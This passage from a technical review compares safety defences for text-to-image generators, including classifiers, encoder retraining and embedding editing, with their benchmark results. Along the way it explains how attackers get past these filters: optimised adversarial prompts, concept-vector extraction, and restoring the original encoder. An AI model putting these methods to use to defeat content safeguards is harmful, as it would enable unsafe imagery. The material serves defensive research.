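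Training pulls the concept's vector toward the unsafe prompt that contains the concept. It pushes the vector away from the safe version of that prompt and from the other prompts in the batch. The safe version shares most of its words with the unsafe one, so the layer has to learn which words make the prompt unsafe. Leaving the safe prompts out of training lowered the AUROC on adversarial prompts from 0.908 to 0.587.

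In use, Latent Guard computes a distance for every concept on the list:

*D* = 1 − cos(*h*_c, *h*_p)

Latent Guard refuses a prompt if its distance to any concept is below a threshold γ. For example, if γ is 0.4 and a prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to "murder", the distance is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so Latent Guard refuses the prompt.

An operator can change the concept list without retraining, because a new concept needs only its own vector. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts not used in training. The AUROC was 0.944 for prompts that named the concept, 0.913 for prompts that used a synonym and 0.915 for adversarial prompts. A plain word blacklist was slightly more accurate than Latent Guard when the prompt named the concept (89.5% against 86.7%), but much less accurate on synonyms (48.2% against 82.4%). Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond.

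Latent Guard's weakness is that someone has to list the concepts it checks for. Its accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing set of prompts, fell from 79.4% with the full list to 54.8% with a tenth of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the list, and that prompts written by a language model may differ from those of real users. When Wang and colleagues later tested Latent Guard on their own collection, it caught only 50% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14% of COCO captions.

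### The end-of-text row as a summary

SafeGuider uses a single vector to represent the whole prompt and has no list of concepts. Qi and colleagues argue that the end-of-text row of the encoder's output is that vector.

SafeGuider's first evidence is a plot of the attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder for the prompt "A man holding a red umbrella while walking in the rain". In all 12 layers, the end-of-text token attended to every other token. In all 2,000 COCO captions and all the adversarial prompts from P4D, the end-of-text token attended to the other tokens more than any other token did.

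That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because CLIP's causal mask prevents every earlier token from attending to the whole prompt, which nearly guarantees the result. A better reason to trust this row is that CLIP's training used it as the summary of the caption, so the encoder had to put the meaning there.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much of the end-of-text token's attention goes to meaningful words such as "man" and "umbrella". The share rose from 81.3% in the first six layers to 82.1% in the last six on COCO, and from 74.7% to 75.2% on P4D. They describe this as a progression from scattered to focused attention, but changes of less than one percentage point are weak evidence for that.

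For a classifier, it matters more whether the rows of safe and unsafe prompts differ. The team measured this with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of vectors that is close to zero when both come from the same distribution. The distance from harmless captions was 0.993 for MMA-Diffusion's made-up words and 0.496 for META, a set of unsafe prompts that often use euphemisms.

These distances show that the groups are separable, but safety may not be the only reason. Each group came from a single collection, and the harmless prompts came from Conceptual Captions, a set of image captions from the web. Strings of made-up words would be separable from captions whatever they were designed to produce.

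### The classifier and the search

The classifier is a three-layer network that turns the 768 numbers of the end-of-text row into a safety score *s* between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues collected 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 META prompts and 2,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, and trained on about 80% of them. The loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*₁) Σ log *s*ᵢ − (1/*N*₀) Σ log(1 − *s*ᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the *N*₁ harmless prompts and the second over the *N*₀ unsafe ones. Averaging each group separately gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. A generator with a different encoder may need a retrained classifier, as the T5 encoder in Flux.1 did.

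If *s* is above 0.5, the prompt goes to the denoiser as it is. Otherwise SafeGuider starts a beam search, a method that explores many options step by step but keeps only the best few at each step. It first removes each token in turn and records how much the safety score rises, which shows which tokens contribute most to the problem. It then tries removing combinations of tokens, keeping the six best candidates at each step for up to 25 steps. With *e* for the end-of-text row of the original prompt and *e*′ for that of a candidate, the search looks for the highest safety score subject to two conditions:

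*s*(*e*′) ≥ 0.8 and cos(*e*′, *e*) ≥ 0.5

The following example uses invented scores for the prompt "a bloody sword on a wooden table".

| Remaining words | Safety score | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bloody sword on a wooden table | 0.20 | 1.00 | Flagged, so the search begins |
| a bloody on a wooden table | 0.35 | 0.74 | Kept as a candidate |
| a sword on a wooden table | 0.72 | 0.86 | Kept as a candidate |
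| a on a wooden table | 0.95 | 0.46 | Rejected as too far from the original |
| sword on a wooden table | 0.83 | 0.81 | Accepted |

If a user had typed "a sword on a wooden table", SafeGuider would have accepted it, because its score of 0.72 is above the 0.5 threshold. The search continues because the threshold there is 0.8. This stricter threshold provides a safety margin, but it can also make the search remove harmless words. Operators can lower it if they care more about faithfulness.

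The search deletes tokens and re-encodes the rest, though Qi and colleagues describe the repair as a change to the embedding. The denoiser therefore receives the encoder's output for a real sequence of tokens, even if the sequence is ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting unsafe content from the encoder's internal vectors often lowered image quality, because the resulting embeddings were unlike normal ones. They also tested deletion on 100 prompts, where removing the tokens that their own method identified as unsafe cut the number of unsafe images from 87 to 5. However, they warn that deletion can badly disrupt what the user meant.

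However, SafeGuider can only delete words, so it can't write clothes into a prompt as POSI can. It relies on the denoiser to draw a clothed figure once the offending words are gone. For "japanese body", the only possible repairs are "japanese" and "body".

### Detection, repair and cost

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three number columns of this table show the percentage of unsafe prompts each filter accepted. The last column shows how much of the nudity SafeGuider removed from the pictures, as counted by NudeNet.

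| Sexual prompts | OpenAI's filter | GuardT2I | SafeGuider | Nudity removed by SafeGuider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META | 96.87 | 26.33 | 2.05 | 86.61 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 30.34 | 17.70 | 1.12 | 93.32 |
| I2P | 91.00 | 25.46 | 5.48 | 83.33 |
| SneakyPrompt | 33.00 | 6.50 | 2.78 | 88.52 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 25.93 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 81.71 |
| P4D | 70.18 | 11.01 | 0.46 | 82.57 |

SafeGuider accepted the fewest unsafe prompts in every set, including the four not used in its training. The 0.01% for Ring-A-Bell presumably means zero, because the other filters' results fit a set of 243 prompts, where one miss would be 0.41%.

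SafeGuider also removed more nudity than ESD, SLD, SafeGen or Stable Diffusion's safety checker on all six sets. On prompts about violence, hatred and other themes, it removed 93% to 96% of the harmful content, compared with 90% to 94% for SLD at its maximum strength. These figures don't measure whether the repaired pictures kept the harmless part of the request. The only evidence for that is examples.

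SafeGuider barely affected harmless captions. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.70% of Conceptual Captions and 0.15% of 2,000 COCO captions, and the CLIP score on COCO stayed at 28.41. When the team ran the search on every prompt instead of only the flagged ones, the score fell to 28.29.

GuardT2I wrongly refused 73% of the same Conceptual Captions prompts and 48% of the COCO captions. In Wang and colleagues' own test, it flagged only 7.8% of COCO captions while catching 71% of unsafe prompts. The difference probably comes from the choice of threshold, so the first figures may understate what GuardT2I can do.

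The choice of harmless prompts also favours SafeGuider. It flagged 98.6% of the I2P prompts on non-sexual themes, and Qi and colleagues count all of these as correct detections. But Liu and colleagues found that only 36.5% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts without a safeguard were inappropriate. As with GuardT2I, a system that only distinguished image-generator prompts from captions would get similar scores. Some of the harmless captions contain risky words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", but Qi and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate for them.

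SafeGuider adds time mainly on flagged prompts. Generation took 64.98 seconds per prompt without SafeGuider and 65.02 with the classifier alone (the paper's text gives 69.02, which appears to be a misprint). Running the search on every prompt raised this to 87.60 seconds, about a third longer. The complete system averaged 76.85 seconds, which would be consistent with about half of the test prompts being flagged. The average increase would be much smaller for a service with mostly harmless traffic.

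### Attention heads and sets of examples

AEIOU, the attention-head detector by Wang and colleagues, also works at the end-of-text position. It finds each head's unsafe direction *u* by linear discriminant analysis, which separates the averages of the two groups while keeping each group compact. With *c* for the vector that a head adds at the end-of-text position, a prompt's score is the average component along *u* over all *N* heads, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder has 144:

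score = (1/*N*) Σ ⟨*c*, *u*⟩ / ‖*u*‖

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses the prompt. AEIOU caught 98.3% of unsafe prompts with a false positive rate of 0.85%, and took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt. Training it without adversarial prompts barely changed the result.

Trained on only five safe and five unsafe prompts, AEIOU still caught 91.7% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe ones. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, and it would be useful to an operator with few examples. It also suggests that the test is easy. All the harmless prompts were COCO captions, and the team had removed any with sensitive words, so differences in style could again account for part of the accuracy.

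Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, object to comparing a prompt with one forbidden concept at a time, as Latent Guard does, because an attacker can adjust the wording until the similarity falls just below the threshold. Their system stores the vectors of many labelled prompts and finds the 11 harmful and 11 harmless ones nearest to the new prompt. A small network then judges the prompt from its similarity to both groups. The idea is that an attacker may manage to make a prompt less similar to one harmful example but will find it hard to make it resemble a whole group of harmless ones.

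In one example, "a man licking a woman's hair", the word "licking" makes the nearest stored concept an explicit one, but the method compares the prompt with both groups and leaves it unchanged.

For flagged prompts, Disciplined Diffusion generates the picture and then blurs the unsafe parts. To find these parts, it adds noise to one patch of the latent at a time and measures how much the picture's similarity to the harmful neighbours drops. A large drop marks the patch as unsafe. Blurring only these parts preserves the rest of the picture, but the method requires a full generation and many extra decoding passes for each flagged prompt.

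The evidence for SafeGuider is hard to interpret. SafeGuider removed 99.5% of nudity on SneakyPrompt's natural-word prompts in the main test, but 92.8% in a later test of its components on apparently the same set. At the default threshold, Stable Diffusion's safety checker still classified the images from 14% to 20% of adversarial prompts as harmful. The paper says the outputs are not blurred and shows people with clothes added, which blurring could not produce. Its formula sends prompts that score below the threshold to repair, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts, but the reported results show fewer.

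### What one vector can miss

SafeGuider's classifier checks only the end-of-text row of the prompt embedding, but the denoiser uses all 77 rows, so a harmless end-of-text row does not guarantee a harmless picture. For example, Yu and colleagues turned a dog into a cat by replacing a single word's row, while the end-of-text row still summarised a prompt about a dog.

SafeGuider's results on P4D suggest that this gap matters in practice. The classifier accepted only 0.46% of the prompts, yet 17% of the nudity remained, so nearly all of it must have come from prompts that SafeGuider had flagged and repaired. If the search reached its target, those repaired prompts had safety scores of at least 0.8, and the denoiser still generated nudity. Alternatively, the search may sometimes have run out of steps, NudeNet may have made mistakes, or the denoiser may have added nudity that no row encoded.

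Latent Guard provides some indirect evidence, since its cross-attention can weigh every row. When Liu and colleagues replaced the cross-attention with a simpler layer, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.818 on adversarial prompts but only from 0.985 to 0.975 on prompts that named the concept. Access to individual rows may therefore matter most when someone is trying to hide the content. But the replacement also removed the concept's influence on the prompt's vector, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading more rows.

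Qi and colleagues consider the problem only in terms of deliberate attacks. They replaced the end-of-text row in an unsafe prompt's embedding with one from a harmless prompt, and found that this could get past SafeGuider. They argue that an attacker who can only enter text could not use this method, because self-attention links the rows and no coherent prompt would produce the altered embedding. This argument is reasonable for that exact embedding, but an attacker only needs some prompt whose word rows lead to an unsafe picture and whose end-of-text row scores as safe.

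Qi and colleagues searched for such prompts by adapting the MMA-Diffusion attack to P4D prompts. The attack minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for producing unsafe content and one for evading the classifier. When it optimised only for evasion, 7.34% of prompts got past the classifier, but only 13.33% of those produced unsafe pictures, an overall success rate of about 1%. The best weighting of the two losses raised that rate to 1.84%. They conclude that the two goals conflict, because removing the signs that the classifier detects also removes the unsafe meaning.

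Wang and colleagues adapted the same attack to AEIOU and had far more success. Human judges counted 28 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 75 against the unprotected model. Once a prompt had passed the check by a small margin, their version did less to evade it and concentrated on the unsafe content. Adding 25 of the successful prompts to AEIOU's training data, with extra weight, cut the number of successes from 28 to 6. The two tests used different prompts and defences, but the contrast suggests that SafeGuider's 1.84% may be partly due to a weaker attack.

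Wang and colleagues describe the MMA-Diffusion loss as also pulling the whole prompt embedding toward that of an explicit prompt. If this includes the end-of-text row, the two losses in Qi and colleagues' attack pulled that row in opposite directions, so a conflict was unavoidable. An attack that imitated only the explicit prompt's word rows would test the gap more directly, but Qi and colleagues report none.

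## SafeText and Distorting Embedding Space: retraining the text encoder

SafeText and Distorting Embedding Space retrain the text encoder so that an unsafe prompt no longer produces the embedding that led to an unsafe image. They leave the denoiser unchanged, and the finished system contains no classifier, word list or prompt rewriter. SafeGuider, by contrast, keeps the original encoder and checks its output.

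SafeText (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) retrains the text encoder because methods that change the denoiser also alter many of the images generated from harmless prompts. Two earlier methods, Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn, also retrain the encoder. Safe-CLIP moves CLIP's embeddings of unsafe text and images toward safe ones. AdvUnlearn uses the loss from ESD, the concept-erasure method, to train the encoder until the denoiser predicts nearly the same noise for an unsafe prompt as it would without a prompt. AdvUnlearn therefore needs the denoiser during training, whereas SafeText uses only the encoder's output.

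### SafeText's two losses

SafeText trains a copy of the encoder against the frozen original. With *E* for the original, *E*′ for the copy, *p* for harmless prompts and *q* for unsafe ones, training minimises

*L* = mean ‖*E*′(*p*) − *E*(*p*)‖ + λ · mean |cos(*E*′(*q*), *E*(*q*))|

where λ is 0.2. The distance term keeps harmless prompts where they were. The cosine term falls as the new embedding of an unsafe prompt turns away from the old one, and it reaches zero when the two are at right angles.

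Before training, the copy and the original agree, so the distance is 0, the cosine is 1 and the loss is 0.2. Any improvement must lower the loss, so the formula, taken literally, keeps the average harmless training prompt within a distance of 0.2 from its old embedding. The cosine term is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at a right angle to its old one, so pushing it further doesn't reduce the loss. Hu and colleagues also tried the formula without the absolute value, which pushes unsafe embeddings toward the opposite of their old direction, and got worse results.

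SafeText's loss doesn't specify where the embedding of an unsafe prompt should end up. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions has many directions at right angles to it, and SafeText relies on most of them being harmless. A request for a nude on a beach could produce a clothed figure on a beach or something unrelated. The published scores don't measure how much of the harmless part of such a request is preserved.

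The training data came from a public collection of 7.9 million prompts from Civitai, a site where people share prompts for image generators. Each prompt has a rating from 0 to 32 for unsafe content. Hu and colleagues took 30,000 harmless prompts rated 1 or lower and 30,000 unsafe ones rated above 8, and used a text classifier to confirm both groups. They did not train on prompts rated from 2 to 8, which probably include many of the hardest cases.

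Training ran for five epochs. With more epochs, protection stopped improving, while the images for harmless prompts kept drifting further from the originals.

### Direction and length

The Euclidean term measures changes in both the direction and the length of a vector, while the cosine term measures only changes in direction. Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a controlled experiment on the original encoder's embeddings.

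They changed each embedding in one of two ways, either rotating it without changing its length or lengthening it without changing its direction. Both changes moved the vector the same distance. For example, moving a vector of length 20 by a distance of 20 can either double its length or rotate it by 60 degrees. They then generated an image from each changed embedding and counted the exposed body parts.

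A change of size 20 to the embeddings of unsafe prompts removed 99.3% of the nudity when it changed their direction, but only 35.7% when it increased their length. The cross-attention formula suggests that direction matters more because changing it changes what the keys and values represent, whereas lengthening the embedding only multiplies them by a common factor. This sharpens the attention weights and strengthens the text's influence, but still points the denoiser toward the same content.

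Both kinds of change heavily altered the images generated from harmless prompts. A large change in an embedding's direction removes nudity at least partly because it removes much of what the prompt described, so the first result does not establish that embeddings have a specific harmful direction that a safeguard could target.

SafeText's loss uses Euclidean distance for harmless prompts and the cosine for unsafe ones. If it rewarded Euclidean distance for unsafe prompts, training could lower the loss by lengthening their embeddings, which leaves much of the nudity in the generated images. If it used only the cosine for harmless prompts, their embeddings could change length without penalty. Hu and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two measures. Euclidean distance for harmless prompts gave much lower LPIPS scores than the cosine did, and combining it with the cosine for unsafe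 prompts gave the best protection.

### SafeText's results

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Protection is the percentage reduction in the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet counted in the images. The "captions" column refers to 1,000 machine-written captions of pornographic images.

| Method | Captions | I2P | SneakyPrompt | LPIPS on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
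| SLD, maximum | 59.6 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 0.572 | 53.0 |
| ESD | 82.6 | 86.7 | 79.2 | 0.502 | 47.2 |
| SafeGen | 97.0 | 88.6 | 96.0 | 0.581 | 54.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 94.4 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 0.512 | 48.6 |
| SafeText | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 0.218 | 28.4 |

SafeText removed the most nudity on these sets and four others. Its I2P set has only 229 prompts, far fewer than usual, because the team had GPT-4o discard the ones it considered safe.

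SafeText's large lead on harmless prompts shows that it preserves the original model's pictures better than the other methods do. An operator may well value this, but the scores don't rank the methods by image quality or by how well the pictures fit the prompts. Both LPIPS and FID here compare the protected model's pictures with those the unprotected model drew from the same prompts and seeds. SafeText's distance term trains the encoder to leave its output for harmless prompts unchanged, so the method directly optimises for this similarity. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the worst LPIPS on COCO, at 0.640, but it is a separate model and would draw different pictures whatever its quality.

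The attacks also differed in how directly they targeted the defense. SneakyPrompt searched for new prompts against each protected model, while Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion built their prompts with a substitute encoder and so did not exploit weaknesses specific to SafeText's encoder. Hu and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work. They report similar protection on five other generators, but again only against nudity.

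### Distorting Embedding Space: choosing a destination

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) describes Distorting Embedding Space (DES), which assigns each unsafe prompt a target embedding. Ahn and Jung trained it on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from the sexual category of Latent Guard's data.

DES pairs each unsafe prompt with the safe prompt whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to its own. The paired prompts are largely unrelated in meaning. In the published examples, DES pairs a prompt about a student blushing at an attractive teacher with one about zebras at sunset, and it uses the same zebra prompt for two other unsafe prompts. Latent Guard's data already included a safe rewrite of each unsafe prompt. Using those rewrites as targets would have preserved more of the request, but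 Ahn and Jung expected more distant targets to make the encoder more robust.

They found that even these safe embeddings had a positive similarity to the embedding of the word "nudity". DES therefore subtracts that direction from each one. With *s* for the chosen safe embedding and *n* for the embedding of "nudity", the target is

*t* = *s* − α · *n* / ‖*n*‖

where α is 200. As an invented example, suppose *s* has a length of 250 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to *n*. Its component along *n* is then 75. The subtraction turns this into −125, and the target's cosine similarity to *n* becomes about −0.46. Training pulls each unsafe prompt's new embedding *ũ* toward its target by minimising the average of 1 − cos(*ũ*, *t*).

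The subtraction accounts for most of the protection. Ahn and Jung measured the attack success rate, their term for the unsafe ratio on adversarial prompts, for different targets.

| Target | Unsafe ratio (%) | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe prompt | 54.13 | 26.32 |
| Random safe prompt | 44.39 | 25.82 |
| Least similar safe prompt | 38.50 | 25.75 |
| Least similar, α = 50 | 20.74 | 25.97 |
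| Least similar, α = 100 | 9.10 | 26.00 |
| Least similar, α = 200 | 0.52 | 25.52 |
| Least similar, α = 300 | 0.30 | 24.87 |

Choosing a distant safe prompt instead of a close one lowered the ratio by about 16 percentage points, and subtracting the nudity direction lowered it by another 38. The table doesn't test subtraction with close safe prompts. If that combination worked nearly as well, DES could keep more of the user's request with little loss of safety.

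### Neutralising "nudity" and holding harmless prompts in place

Moving the embeddings of whole prompts might leave a usable representation of nudity elsewhere in the encoder. Ring-A-Bell exploits such a representation by averaging the differences between embeddings of prompts with and without the concept. It adds the resulting vector to the embedding of another prompt, then searches for text with a similar embedding. DES therefore includes a separate loss, 1 − cos(*ñ*, *e*₀), which pulls the new embedding of "nudity" (*ñ*) toward that of an empty prompt (*e*₀). An attacker who extracts the concept from the retrained encoder should then get something close to meaningless.

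The attacker can still extract it from the original CLIP, which is public. This loss lowered the average unsafe ratio only modestly, from 1.01% to 0.52%.

Harmless prompts need their own loss because all prompts pass through the same weights. For a harmless prompt with old embedding *s* and new embedding *s̃*, DES minimises

[1 − cos(*s̃*, *s*)] + [1 − cos(*s̃* + α · *n* / ‖*n*‖, *s*)]

The left bracket keeps the direction of the embedding unchanged. The right bracket adds the nudity direction to the new embedding before comparing it with the old one. According to Ahn and Jung, this makes the loss larger for prompts unrelated to nudity and smaller for prompts close to it, so training protects clearly harmless prompts most.

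The formula also pulls harmless embeddings away from nudity, because the right bracket is lowest when *s̃* equals *s* minus the added vector. The paper doesn't discuss this effect, which may explain why including it cut the unsafe ratio from 1.76% to 0.52%. The average picture did not get worse by CLIP score, which rose slightly from 25.43 to 25.52.

Neither bracketed term measures vector length, although length affected harmless pictures in SafeText's experiment. DES still works, possibly because CLIP's encoder ends with a normalisation step that keeps the length of its output vectors fairly constant.

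The complete loss weights the part for harmless prompts at 0.3 and the other two parts at 0.7. Training with only the loss on unsafe prompts lowered the unsafe ratio to 0.35%, but the CLIP score dropped to 9.63 and the FID rose to 106.34.

### How well DES works

The first five number columns give unsafe ratios for Stable Diffusion 1.5, in per cent, as measured by NudeNet. FID here compares the generated images with COCO photographs, so its values aren't comparable with SafeText's figures.

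| Method | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.16 | 73.93 | 98.13 | 94.93 | 78.04 | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Safe-CLIP | 12.10 | 21.21 | 65.42 | 50.37 | 37.28 | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| ESD | 0.81 | 8.50 | 26.17 | 26.10 | 15.40 | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.61 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| DES | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 15.44 | 25.52 |

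DES and AdvUnlearn both stop nearly all of these attacks, and the gap between them is small in absolute terms, but DES does much less damage to harmless images. Ahn and Jung chose α and the loss weights by comparing results on the same attack sets, so the 0.52% figure is somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings also gave low ratios, so the finding doesn't depend on one exact setting.

Attackers with full access to the retrained model succeeded more often. UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises a prompt directly against the protected generator, succeeded 18.31% of the time against DES and 19.72% against AdvUnlearn. Four such attacks had an average success rate of 6.47% against DES. Unsafe content can also bypass the text encoder through an input image. When Stable Diffusion's inpainting version received an image and an adversarial prompt, about 20% of the results were unsafe with DES, though NudeNet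 already flagged 16% of the input images.

On harmless prompts, DES lowered the CLIP score by 0.94, though its FID was slightly better than the original model's. Individual prompts that mention bare skin can lose far more. The score for "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch" fell from 30.34 to 22.06. Ahn and Jung also compared the quarter of COCO captions closest to "nudity" with the quarter furthest from it. The average loss was 0.84 for the close group and 0.99 for the distant one. This comparison may miss larger losses near the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, because COCO has few captions about bodies and most of the "close" quarter may be nowhere near that boundary.

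Some of the training prompts suggest where DES would overreach. One prompt in the unsafe set describes a historical document about women punished as prostitutes, and the search paired it with granola bars in a hiker's backpack. Another describes women marching for their rights after others had labelled them with a slur. Neither prompt asks for a sexual picture. Training the encoder to move such prompts away from their original meaning could make it unreliable for history and journalism.

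Protection was weaker on generators with several encoders. Ahn and Jung trained each encoder separately. The averages below cover I2P and the four attack sets.

| Generator | Unsafe ratio before DES (%) | Unsafe ratio after DES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.77 | 14.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 36.13 | 22.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.61 | 14.10 |
| FLUX.1 | 51.86 | 9.47 |

The 90-second training time that Ahn and Jung advertise holds for the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a data-centre graphics card. The large T5 encoder in FLUX.1 took 160 minutes per pass, or more than five hours for the two passes, because it didn't fit in the card's memory. They estimate that better hardware would make this 1.5 to 8 times faster. The operator makes this change only once, so even five hours is a short time.

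DES can cover other content with more training prompts and a broader concept in place of "nudity". A version that neutralised "nudity, blood, politics" lowered the average unsafe ratio across six other I2P categories from 30.06% to 1.88%, as measured by Q16. The wider coverage also worsened the FID to 19.10 and reduced the CLIP score to 24.90.

### Offensive words inside pictures

Newer generators can draw legible writing, which creates a different problem. An otherwise harmless picture, such as a panda holding a sign, can contain a slur. To study this, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) introduced the ToxicBench benchmark in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*. It combines 218 prompt templates with 437 offensive words, 100 of which they kept out of training.

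Defences built for visual content miss most such pictures. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught between 27% and 46% of them, depending on the generator, and a classifier for unsafe scenes caught at most 16%. *Memes Without Hate Speech* (Koltermann, 2026), an article for the CISPA research centre, quotes Kumar's explanation that these detectors recognise visual features such as nudity but not the meaning of embedded text.

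Kumar and colleagues extracted the words from generated pictures with character-recognition software and passed them to a toxicity classifier. This helped, but not enough. It caught 91% of the offensive pictures from Flux but only 50% of those from SDXL, although the same classifier flagged all the words when given them as plain text. Generators often misspell words, and the software can miss a slur with one wrong letter that a person would still recognize. Checking the prompt has a different weakness, because some words are offensive only beside a particular image.

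Safe-CLIP, which was retrained for visual safety, didn't solve the problem either. It made offensive words harder to read, but it damaged harmless words almost as much. This is likely because spelling slurs and greetings depends on the same abilities, so a general disturbance of the embedding affects both.

In one version of their study, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) retrained the two CLIP encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of offensive and harmless prompts, one of two remedies they tried. GPT-4 supplied a harmless replacement for each offensive word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". Training then moved the new encoder's output for the offensive prompt toward the original encoder's output for the harmless one. Unlike the losses used in SafeText and DES, the printed loss has no term that keeps the output for harmless prompts close to the original.

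Distorting Embedding Space reports first trying to push offensive prompts away from their old embeddings, as SafeText does, but finding the loss too small to train with. This may be because training starts from an identical copy of the encoder. The cosine similarity between two identical vectors is at its maximum, where small changes barely affect it, so the gradient is almost zero. SafeText reports no such difficulty, perhaps because its optimiser, Adam, scales up very small gradients. Moving the embeddings towards a fixed target avoids the problem.

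The version published in 2026 leaves the encoders frozen and trains the denoiser on pairs of pictures. For each offensive prompt, Kumar and colleagues generated a picture, then regenerated it with a harmless word while reusing the denoiser's internal activations, so that little changed except the writing. They added noise to the offensive picture and trained the denoiser to recover the harmless one, still under the offensive prompt. They updated only the few attention layers responsible for drawing text. They stopped retraining CLIP because it "consistently underperformed" the new method and doesn't suit every generator.

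This table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3 before and after each remedy. The edit distances count the letter changes needed to turn the extracted text into the requested word, so lower means more accurate writing. The closest-match version uses only the part of the extracted text that best fits the word. The F1 score measures how well the extracted letters match the requested ones, and higher is more accurate.

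| Trained part | Measure | Harmless words | Offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoders | Closest-match edit distance | 1.70 → 2.45 | 1.00 → 3.05 |
| CLIP encoders | Full edit distance | 2.30 → 6.95 | 1.40 → 5.96 |
| CLIP encoders | F1 score | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |
| Denoiser layers | Closest-match edit distance | 2.27 → 4.34 | 1.84 → 5.47 |

The evidence for the encoder version is mixed. It damaged offensive words far more than harmless ones when measured by closest-match distance, about equally by full distance, and less by F1 score. The measures may disagree because the retrained model added stray text around the requested word, which only the closest-match distance ignores. A user who wanted a clean sign would still notice that text. The team also left out Stable Diffusion 3's T5 encoder, so the test doesn't show whether the method works when a third encoder still passes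 on the original word.

Training the denoiser gave clearer results but still degraded harmless output. In a study with human participants, the recognition rate fell from 79% to 27% for offensive words, from 76% to 11% for deliberately misspelled ones, and from 83% to 55% for harmless words. The CLIP score for harmless prompts dropped from 91.4 to 85.1 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 82.2 to 71.4 on SDXL, although Koltermann writes that the method leaves image quality unaffected.

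Retraining an encoder can steer the subject of a picture away from nudity, but these results suggest that controlling the exact letters on a sign requires changing the part of the generator that draws them.

### Replacing and sharing the encoder

A retrained encoder has the same size and structure as the original, so it adds no time to generation. Users also can't bypass it by deleting a separate component, as they can with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. Anyone who runs the model as supplied gets the protection.

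However, anyone with a local copy of the model can put the original encoder back. SafeText and DES leave the denoiser untouched, so this would presumably restore the unsafe behaviour in full. Neither paper tests this. In Ahn and Jung's tests, even the attackers with full access kept the retrained encoder and tried to defeat it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that changing a model's weights protects open models in a way that filters can't. This argument is weak for a generator that is already public, because the original files remain available whichever part is retrained. It is stronger for a new generator whose developer releases only the protected version. Users would then have no public copy of the original denoiser, but they could still replace a retrained CLIP with the original, which OpenAI published separately.

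Retraining an encoder can also disrupt other systems that share it. Suppose a service uses one copy of CLIP for its generator, image search and a prompt filter such as Latent Guard or SafeGuider. SafeText would move the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from those the filter was trained to detect, so the filter might start accepting these prompts. Searches for medical or artistic nudes could also return unrelated pictures. The service can avoid both problems by keeping a separate, unmodified copy of the encoder for search and filtering.

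A retrained encoder also doesn't provide some information that an operator might want. It outputs only an embedding, with no indication of whether the training changed it, while SafeGuider produces a score for each prompt and a record of what it deleted. Adjusting the strength of the safeguard requires training the encoder again, whereas a method that edits embeddings after an unmodified encoder can adjust the strength for each request.

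## Embedding Sanitizer, SafeRedir and CALM: editing the prompt embedding

An operator can edit the prompt embedding after the text encoder produces it and before the denoiser uses it, leaving both models unchanged. PromptSan-Modify does this by running a small optimisation for each flagged prompt. Faster methods train a network to make the edit or calculate it from a fixed list of unsafe words. All of these methods have to remove the unsafe meaning from an embedding that also encodes the rest of the user's request.

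### Embedding Sanitizer: a harm score for each token

Embedding Sanitizer (ES), which appeared in 2024 and was later revised, is a network of 43 million parameters between the encoder and the denoiser. A six-layer transformer reads the prompt embedding and estimates the harmful part of each row. A smaller network then turns each estimate into a score between 0 and 1. With *e* for a row, *v* for its estimated harmful part and *s* for its score, the denoiser receives

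*e*′ = *e* − α · *s* · *v*

where α sets the strength. An operator can change α at any time without retraining.

In "a nude person", ES gives "nude" a score of 0.99 and "person" a score of 0.61. In "a fashionable person", the score for "person" is close to zero. In the first prompt, the embedding row for "person" comes after "nude" and has absorbed some of its meaning.

ES learns from seven pairs of unsafe and safe words: nude and dressed, illegal and legal, violent and peaceful, hateful and loving, harassed and respected, harmful and helpful, shocking and soothing. To make a training example, its developers string together random tokens from CLIP's vocabulary and insert some of the unsafe words. They then copy the string and replace each unsafe word with its safe partner. The developers argue that word order has little effect on image generators, and in their tests random strings gave better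 protection than coherent sentences.

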